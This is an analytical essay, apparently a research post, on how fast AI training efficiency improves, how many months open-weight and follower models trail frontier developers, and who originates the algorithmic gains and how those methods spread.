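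Other problems make progress look faster than it is. Besides training aimed at popular tests, test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used when answering, as in the Qwen example. The compute figures mostly exclude post-training, which Scher thinks took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of his models, though not for Grok 4. The index also includes tests of recent skills, such as using software tools, that nobody trained for in 2023, and some scores for older models are estimates.

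Scher still expected catch-up progress of about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The commenter expected somewhat less but agreed that 3× was too low. They ended up with similar forecasts for September 2026. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the baseline, which scored 65.9 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that someone would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the commenter predicted about a thirteenth.

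These forecasts are hard to score because Artificial Analysis has changed its index since they were made. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives the best public model in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65 on the new index. DeepSeek had already scored 65 on the old one a year earlier.

### Why Ho settles on 10×

The *Rosetta Stone* study of AI benchmarks, which Ho also worked on, tries to avoid the problem of short, noisy lines. It assumes that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where b stands for software quality. It first finds k from models that one company trained in different sizes with nearly the same methods. An analyst can then calculate b for every other model and see how fast b rises.

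The main estimate is 6× a year, but its value for k comes from only 12 of Meta's Llama models, in three families. Depending on the family, the result ranges from 2× to 50×. Other versions of the analysis gave 20× and 10×. Scher objects that relying on three families is no sounder than fitting lines to more models. Epoch AI also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

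Ho's own guess, based on this literature as a whole, is 10× a year (2× to 50×), including post-training. He finds no single estimate very convincing, but he gives some weight to the fact that different approaches are all consistent with rates of several times a year. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. From how MMLU scores rise with compute in OpenAI's other models, he calculates an improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

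Prices also suggest a rate below Scher's upper figure. By one estimate that Scher cites, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 5× to 10× a year. Efficiency accounts for about 3× a year, and competition and cheaper hardware account for the rest. Running a model is different from training one, so he treats the price trend as only a small reason to lower his estimate.

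Catch-up progress of 10× to 20× a year seems a reasonable central guess, though the true rate could be much lower or higher. Progress at the frontier is probably slower.

### How many months followers trail

Most studies that measure the lag in months compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This comparison is an imperfect stand-in for one between followers and leaders. Most of the best open models come from Chinese companies, while the best closed ones come from American companies.

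Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. In an update, it found a lag of four months for January to May 2026. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI took the best open model on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and counted the days since the last date on which no closed model was significantly better.

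Four months is a generous estimate of how close the open models were, because an open model could count as having caught up while still scoring lower. Epoch AI tested whether a gap was significant by recalculating the index many times with randomly resampled test results. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, it counted as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

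Analysts who measure the lag only on the day an open model comes out tend to get shorter times. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds the first closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index. By this measure, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. But the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If open developers released a new best model every three months, each 3.4 months behind on its first day, the lag would reach 6.4 months before the next release and average about five. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth between releases.

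The most recent figures, from 3 December 2026, put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). A model three months behind can still be much less capable if the leader has just made a large advance. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

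The same article cites Mozilla's September estimate that the gap is three to six months, and suggests it could grow to nine. This projection assumes that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers down.

### Private tests and cyber tasks

Followers look weaker on tests they can't see in advance. One analysis compares open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight that are at least partly private. In 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the others.

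The method is to set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measure the time from when the first closed model passes each one to when the first open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

The analysts date this gap to January, when it ended, rather than September, when it began. If they dated gaps by when they began, recent months would include only gaps that had already ended, which are the short ones, so the lag would always seem to be shrinking. Dating gaps by when they end avoids this, but the figures then show the age of the closed models that today's best open models match. That may differ from the time open models will need to match today's best closed models.

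By this measure the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so the analysts had to judge, with help from Claude, whether the first model to pass a threshold in the data was plausibly the first overall. Private tests may also understate open models' abilities, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores.

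Even so, other evidence points in the same direction. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers aim more at the public ones. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on Epoch AI's own test of whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photos.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of hacking ability. In mid-2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of leading open models behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for the newer estimate because each seemed likely to be the best open model at hacking when it came out.

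The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was close to GLM-5.2 on the short tasks but did much worse on this long attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests than short tasks, but a follower that is four months behind on short tasks may well be further behind on long ones.

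The narrowing may not have lasted. AISI compared open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

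Followers in general were probably four to nine months behind the leading developers in 2026. The four-month estimate comes from public tests with a lenient standard, and the nine-month estimate comes from private tests.

### What release dates leave out

All these studies date a capability from when a model was released, or at least from when outsiders could test it. Epoch AI warns that this may understate the lead, because the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own immediately, a four-month gap between the releases means the follower is actually seven months behind.

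Followers can also hold models back. Alibaba, for example, keeps its best models closed, so it could look weaker than it is if analysts count only its open ones. This makes little difference in Epoch AI's data, where Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 and the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored 151.6.

An American follower can trail the leader by much less than the best open models do. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. The margins of error are several points wide, so these scores don't support a more precise claim.

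### What a short lag implies about efficiency

The formula from the first section turns a lag back into a ratio of effective compute. With a lag of m months and growth of G× a year, the leader's advantage is

F = G^(m/12)

Here G is the leader's growth rate, because the lags are measured backward in time. The software part of G is therefore progress at the frontier, so Scher's 16× to 60× would be the wrong figure for it. The examples again use G = 15 and G = 50, which correspond to software progress of 3× and 10× a year.

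Suppose a leader trains its best model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a follower has a tenth of that compute but is four months behind. If the leader's training compute grows 5× a year, it was 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP four months ago. The follower now reaches the same capability with 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5.8 times less. The leader has also made some of this efficiency gain since then. If software efficiency improves 3× a year, the leader's methods have improved 1.4-fold in those four months, so the follower is about 4 times as efficient as the leader is today. If it improves 10× a year, the leader's methods have improved 2.2-fold, and the follower is about 2.7 times as efficient.

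The result is sensitive to the lag and the gap in compute. In the table, a number below 1 means the leader is more efficient.

| Lag | Tenfold compute gap, G = 15 | Tenfold gap, G = 50 | Fivefold gap, G = 15 | Fivefold gap, G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 months | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

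The tenfold gap is the weakest input. It is Anthropic's advantage over MiniMax and Zhipu AI in total spending, which includes experiments and serving users as well as training. Since a company with many more customers needs many more chips to serve them, a follower could spend a tenth as much overall and still put a fifth as much into its best training run. A dollar may also buy different amounts of compute in different countries.

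Figures for individual models suggest that followers sometimes match or nearly match a leading model with far less training compute. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth as much. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and almost six months later Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about an eleventh of the compute, though Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Scher says the database typically leaves out most post-training compute. If that is true of these figures, the real ratios could be quite different.

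The catch-up rates provide a rough check. In the worked example, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell 5.8-fold in four months, or 200× a year, which is at the top of Scher's 80% interval. With his 16× to 60× a year, a four-month lag would instead mean that the leader's current training run used 4 to 7 times as much compute as the follower's. The follower would be roughly 1.2 to 2.7 times as efficient as the leader, depending on G. This seems more plausible than a fourfold advantage, though it depends on the same shaky lines.

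Targeting benchmarks has an even larger effect. If a follower is four months behind on public tests because it trained for them, but nine months behind on everything else, much of its apparent efficiency is an artefact of that training. With a tenfold compute gap and a nine-month lag, the follower would be slightly more efficient than the leader at G = 15 and only half as efficient at G = 50. If the leader also had an unreleased model that extended its lead by three months, the follower's relative efficiency would halve at G = 15 and fall by almost two thirds at G = 50.

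The evidence therefore fits followers that are anywhere from somewhat less efficient to moderately more efficient than the leader. It fits poorly with a leader whose secret methods make it many times as efficient as everyone else. A leader with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient would be 15 months ahead at G = 15, and more than 10 months ahead at G = 50. Few of the measured lags are that long. But a follower's efficiency includes whatever it got from the leader, so we can't tell from these figures who discovered the methods that made a short lag possible.

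## Who produces the efficiency gains

The MIT regression by Mertens and colleagues is the most direct attempt to separate a company's own methods from those the whole field shares. Its best-known result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That figure depends heavily on compute estimates for a handful of models, and some of these estimates are probably wrong by a factor of ten or more. The regression also can't show who invented a method. A catalogue of 36 published innovations is more useful for tracing who invented what, although it misses whatever the leading developers kept secret.

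### The terms of the regression

Most of the 809 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the hosting company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Mertens and colleagues added closed models, such as OpenAI's, from other sources. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns 0%. Their equation is

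Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

Y is the score in log-odds, where 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2, so each step adds fewer percentage points as the score nears 100%. β₀ is a constant that sets the overall level. Y rises by β = 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute.

δ depends on when a model came out. The study divides October 2022 to March 2025 into three periods, and every model from the same period gets the same δ. This is the measure of shared progress.

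ν is the developer's own advantage, the "secret sauce". Ten companies each have their own value, and all other developers form three groups by the size of their models. The value stays fixed for the whole sample, so a company that pulled ahead in 2024 would not show up as having done so. ε is the remainder, which covers everything specific to one model, such as extra training for a particular subject.

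An effect of x log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). The δ of the last period is 0.69 higher than that of the first, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times (10^(0.69/0.79)) as much compute as a developer in the last period to reach the same performance.

The sample contains less information than 809 separate training runs would, because many leaderboard entries are existing models that someone trained a little further. Just 211 base models account for 770 entries.

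### Shared progress and secret sauce

The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so shared progress of 7.5× is roughly 3.5× a year, close to the older estimate of about 3×. Three broad periods are probably too coarse to show when that progress happened. The middle period has a δ of 0.70, almost the same as the last, which taken literally would mean that the field made all its shared progress by early 2024 and none in the following year. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult competition mathematics, Mertens and colleagues find a larger gain of 11×.

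The developer effects vary much more than this. Nvidia's models are about 61 times as efficient as those of small developers, and Microsoft's 60.5 times, but DeepSeek's only 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, about 10 and 9 times, have very wide margins of error. A standard 95% interval for OpenAI runs from about 0.2 to 550 times, so the data can't establish that its models are more efficient than a small developer's. The study seems to include at most three models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, since it exempted them from its usual requirement of more than three.

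Models from the same company also differ a lot in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Only Nvidia and Microsoft differ from small developers by a larger factor. Some of this spread must reflect specialisation, since a model tuned for writing code may do badly on a test of general knowledge.

Mertens and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in scores each term explains. Compute explains 32% of it across all models and 45% among models from the ten main companies. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. The share for shared progress is small partly because models from the same period all benefit from it equally, so it can't explain why one of them beats another. The 3% to 10% doesn't measure how much shared progress contributed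 to the field's overall improvement.

### How much compute grew at the frontier

For the frontier result, Mertens and colleagues compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They add up the terms of the equation for each model and calculate compute's share of the total, which rises from 77% to 88%. This share is hard to interpret because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so measuring compute in different units could change the result.

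The change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. By this estimate, compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, which means GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected from its compute.

The contribution of 2.9 reflects a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and both ends of that comparison are doubtful.

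The comparison starts from Llama 2 70B and leaves out GPT-4, a better model released four months earlier, in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Starting from GPT-4 instead reduces the growth from 5,000-fold to 190-fold.

At the other end, Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. They took the figure from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes rough estimates for models whose developers disclose little, and they acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and large training runs typically manage around 40% of that. This gives between 1 × 10²⁶ and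 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the LifeArchitect.ai figure is about seven times the top of the range. Even 100,000 H100s running at peak speed for 165 days would not have reached it.

Other evidence also suggests a lower number. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, twice the upper estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster. A page of notes, *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4. If he meant training compute, GPT-4.5 used about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits the estimate from the chips.

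Epoch AI's list of large models gives an even lower figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵, but Epoch inferred it from GPT-4.5's test scores. Using it here would be circular, because the inference assumes a typical level of efficiency, which the regression is supposed to measure.

The table shows how much these choices matter. Every row uses the study's slope of 0.79, though corrected data would change the slope somewhat. Shared progress contributes 0.7 in each row.

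| Starting model | Final model | Growth in compute | Contribution of compute (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000× | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 260× | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 190× | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 22× | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10× | 0.8 |

In the last row, compute and shared progress contribute about equally. The lower compute estimate for GPT-4.5 would also explain most of its apparent inefficiency, because dividing the estimate by 19 raises the model-specific term by 1.0, from −1.3 to about −0.3.

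Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Larger final training runs therefore can't account for much of their improvement. Compute may still have helped indirectly, because developers were using far more of it for experiments.

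### Parameters that sit idle

Because the LifeArchitect estimates were weak, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, and they report that scale still dominates. The best model in the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2% and used 10^25.8 FLOP, about 80 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

This check also has a problem, because the study appears to overstate DeepSeek-V3's training compute by a factor of about 18. The study calculates compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the study's figure, while using only the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI leaves DeepSeek-V3 off its list of models trained with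 at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with the lower figure.

With the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the study's slope, this explains 0.5 of an improvement of 1.8 in log-odds, so better methods and data would account for most of the rest. (The study's own breakdown for this comparison doesn't add up. The parts sum to 1.2, the printed total is 2.5, and the two scores imply 1.8.)

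The same miscount probably explains much of DeepSeek's poor result compared with other developers, because the study attributes a lot of compute to the company that it never used. The GPT-4.5 figure may be too high for the same reason, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's design.

### Small models and their teachers

Counting compute this way also favours companies whose small models learned from larger ones, because it leaves out the compute that went into the larger models.

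In one example, Mertens and colleagues look for the smallest models from the main developers that score at least 15%. The sequence begins with Google's Flan UL2 at 10^23.1 FLOP and ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction that they attribute about equally to the companies' own methods and to shared progress.

Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model and then training the smaller version on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The formula gives 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for this training, which is the study's figure. But Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times the compute used to train Flan UL2. As with DistilBERT, the low figure applies only to a company that already has a good large model.

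Microsoft's high score probably has a similar cause. Its Phi models are small and learned largely from synthetic data, text that other models wrote. In his essay on software progress for Epoch AI, Ho gives Phi as an example of how much training compute such data can save. But those savings depend partly on access to a stronger model. For Phi that model was OpenAI's, so some of Microsoft's measured efficiency would come from a leading developer.

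Mertens and colleagues also ran their regression on only the 61 larger models from the main companies, and the ranking changed completely. The table's compute factors come from the study's published coefficients. The second column uses DeepSeek for comparison because the 61-model sample contains no small developers.

| Developer | All 809 models, relative to small developers | Larger models only, relative to DeepSeek |
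|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | 0.000006× |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | 1.3× |
| 01.AI | 23× | 0.6× |
| xAI | 13× | 7× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 4× |
| Anthropic | 9× | 2.4× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | 0.2× |
| Google | 6× | 1.1× |
| Meta | 5× | 0.1× |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 1× |

When only larger models are counted, Microsoft loses nearly all of its advantage over DeepSeek, and xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic move to the top, as the wake view would predict. But Nvidia falls from first place to last, with an absurd estimate that it is 160,000 times less efficient than DeepSeek. Each company's estimate in this sample probably depends on very few models, so OpenAI's fourfold lead over DeepSeek deserves little weight.

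The estimate of shared progress is just as unstable, at 7.5× in the full sample and about 50× among the larger models. The slope on compute for the larger models is only 0.47, and a flatter slope means it takes more compute to match a given improvement. Errors in the compute figures would flatten the slope, so the true slope for large models could be steeper and the true factor well below 50×.

Whitfill's objection, that developers choose their compute with their methods in mind, applies here too. The developer term removes this problem when one company is better than another throughout the sample, but not when a company's methods improve partway through. If OpenAI saves its largest training runs for its best methods, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. If companies instead use their best methods on small models, the regression underestimates the effect of compute.

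### Reasoning models

The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress depends less on scale when these models are included, though scale is still the largest factor.

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens also omits reinforcement learning. This makes little difference for most models in the sample, because developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. But reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially even when it uses little compute. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, $2 million of reasoning training and $20 million of pre-training match the performance of a $200 million model. OpenAI's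 GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many tasks.

The sample ends just as OpenAI, a leading developer, made its largest recent gain in efficiency. In the four months before DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several tests, OpenAI's methods may have given it a roughly tenfold efficiency advantage on problems where long reasoning helps, most of which it then lost. A fixed developer effect is constant over time, so it couldn't have shown this change even if the data had included the reasoning models.

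### What it costs to discover a method

Extra chips matter for discovery only if discoveries need a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this on 36 published pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only to test the effect of removing a component. He also recorded how much hardware each paper's researchers had.

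The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 could do the same computation in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a full model. Some of the nine still needed many chips. Testing a way to spread training across thousands of GPUs takes only a few training steps, but it requires those GPUs.

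Barnett then asked which innovations a legal limit on compute would have blocked. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s per developer. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

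However, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the requirement grew about 2.5× a year. All eight innovations from 2024 used at least 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a limit at GPT-2's level would have blocked at least seven of them. The median that year was about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

At 40% of an H100's peak speed and $2 an hour, 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $170,000, which is too much for most university groups but cheap for an AI company. DeepSeek-V3's own training run used more than 25 times as much compute. The most expensive innovation on the list, Meta's method of training a model to predict several tokens at once, would cost a little over $500,000. If the trend continues, Barnett expects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or about $1.4 million at the same prices. A company a few months behind the leader could afford many such projects.

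These compute estimates are too low because they cover only the experiments that researchers published. If a team tries 20 ideas for each one that works, the real total could be many times higher. Proving that a method works in a very large model may also take much more compute than inventing it, and few of the papers tested their methods at that scale. However, Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. His list covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the compute needed to discover better reinforcement learning methods.

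Small experiments can still produce methods that matter for large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used small GPT-style models to test methods that should help at any scale, and found a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, became known through a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. Moonshot AI later adapted it for Kimi K2, one of the strongest open models of its time. One commenter on Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts the gain from Muon at about 2×.

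A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can therefore invent important methods, contrary to the stronger versions of the wake view. More compute probably still helps, since it allows more attempts and larger tests, but Barnett's figures don't show how much.

### The leaders' share by origin

By Barnett's count, companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and academic groups produced seven. By author affiliation, eight came from Google (including DeepMind) or OpenAI, five from Meta, five from DeepSeek, and none from Anthropic. If only Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic count as leaders, then leaders produced less than a quarter of the innovations.

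This count is biased against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Barnett could study only models whose developers explain their methods, so the count omits whatever these companies have discovered and kept secret. He also warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Two of DeepSeek's five entries build on American methods. One is a larger test of OpenAI's technique for teaching models to fill in missing text, and the other is a version of predicting several tokens at once, which Meta had published eight months earlier.

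Counting also gives a small saving the same weight as a huge one. The *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarizes the study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes 91% of the measured efficiency gains to two changes. One is the move from an older network design to the Transformer, which Google's researchers invented. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which Google's subsidiary DeepMind found and which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law.

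The leaders originated less than a quarter of innovations if each counts equally, but their share could exceed 90% if innovations are weighted by their effect. The weighted figure is the more relevant one, but it extrapolates from very small models, covers progress only up to 2023 and omits gains from better data. It also credits Google with nearly everything, so it is weak evidence of who is inventing the most now. Reasoning models are some evidence that leaders still make the largest advances, but they are only one case. The strongest conclusion this evidence supports is that leaders have probably produced more than half of the gains.

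### The leaders' share by excess efficiency

The regression doesn't reliably show whether leaders get more out of their compute than followers do. Two of its data points suggest that followers get more. With the corrected figures, GPT-4.5 used about 64 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. At the study's slope, the difference between their scores should take only about eight times as much, which makes DeepSeek-V3 eight times as efficient. With the flatter slope for larger models, it is only twice as efficient. But GPT-4.5 may be unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, and DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of its own reasoning model.

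Developers further from the frontier seem to be well behind. A comment on Byrnes's post compares DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher matched their scores on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute and no distillation. Byrnes replies that data could explain this just as well as secret methods could. DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of text from books, about 20 times as much as the others.

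If a leader's advantage comes from data, it may last longer than one that comes from an algorithm, because a rival can copy an algorithm from a paper but has to buy or make its own data. Byrnes says companies spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts. Even so, anyone can now get good data for free. He cites nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for $73 in training costs, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps a factor of 6, which leaves a factor of about 100 for public methods and data over seven years. His rough guess is that better data alone contributed a factor of 8.

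A leading developer is probably only slightly more efficient than its close followers most of the time, with large but brief exceptions such as the first months of reasoning models. It may be at least ten times as efficient as universities and small developers.

### Dependence, which nobody has measured

No study has measured how much slower the field would be without its leaders. The regression doesn't show where shared methods came from, and Barnett's catalogue shows who published first but not how soon someone else would have had the same idea.

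The answer depends on that delay. Suppose the leader's inventions account for two thirds of all progress, measured in doublings, and other developers would find each method on their own six months later. Without the leader, the field would fall four months behind (two thirds of six months) and then continue at its old speed. If nobody else would ever find those methods, the leader's share by origin would still be two thirds, but losing the leader would permanently cut the field to a third of its old speed.

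The four months between o1 and DeepSeek's R1 don't measure the delay either, because DeepSeek already knew that OpenAI had succeeded and could study what o1 produced. A better test would be an event that stopped one leader's research and the flow of its ideas to others, while leaving everyone else's compute unchanged. Without such a test, it remains possible that losing a leader that invented most of the field's methods would delay the field by only a few months.

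## How methods reach followers, and whom they help most

How much a field depends on its leader comes down partly to how quickly the leader's methods get out. A company may publish a method or release a model that uses it. Employees take what they know to a new job, or talk about it with friends who work elsewhere. Sometimes competitors learn only that something works and have to figure out the rest. (Followers can also train on the leader's outputs, which gives them some of its capabilities without its methods.)

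Close followers seem able to copy important methods within months. But the developer with the most compute can still benefit more than others from a method everyone has.

### Papers and open models

Methods reach competitors most completely through publication. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022, so competitors could read about the two largest known gains in pre-training without hiring the researchers behind them.

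Whole recipes for training models are also public, so a new company can start from published designs and data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay by Patel and Han, compares openly available models and datasets from different years. OLMo-2, a later open model, differs from GPT-2 in many published design details, including how the network represents word order and how training adjusts its parameters. The 2019 dataset OpenWebText had only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

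Leading developers now disclose much less about their best models, so Barnett had to base his catalogue on Meta's and DeepSeek's. The ChinaTalk podcast episode *What it takes to compete in AI* describes AI companies changing from "quasi-academic outfits" to firms that need to make a profit. That fits the decline in disclosure, but it's an impression rather than a count of papers.

Open weights are less informative than a good paper. Anyone who downloads a model can see its design, but not its training data or the experiments that failed. Other developers can still build on the working system. After DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, several other Chinese companies did the same. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it made ERNIE 4.5 open, according to Epoch AI.

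Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, as saying that some Chinese companies with top models only began working on them after DeepSeek's success. Many took about six months to get roughly level with the best open models. This shows how much a newcomer can do with public methods, many of which came in this case from DeepSeek, itself a follower. The six months don't measure how long it takes to catch OpenAI, because the best open models were behind the leaders.

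This supply could end. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open models were the way forward. By April 2026, Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, with open versions to come "eventually", according to Epoch AI.

### Hiring and gossip

An employee who changes jobs can bring knowledge that isn't in papers or model weights, such as which promising ideas turned out to be useless. Epoch AI's Anson Ho mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute. But people also move to the leaders, especially from universities, and Ho says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders may therefore gain more knowledge from the people they hire than they lose when employees leave.

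Meta is the most prominent recent case of a company trying to reach the frontier by hiring. It recruited heavily in 2025 for its new Superintelligence Labs, and its Muse Spark model was about two months behind Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. The new staff probably helped, but Meta also has far more compute than most followers, so its progress doesn't show how much the hiring contributed. A company that hired a leader's researchers without getting more chips would be a better test.

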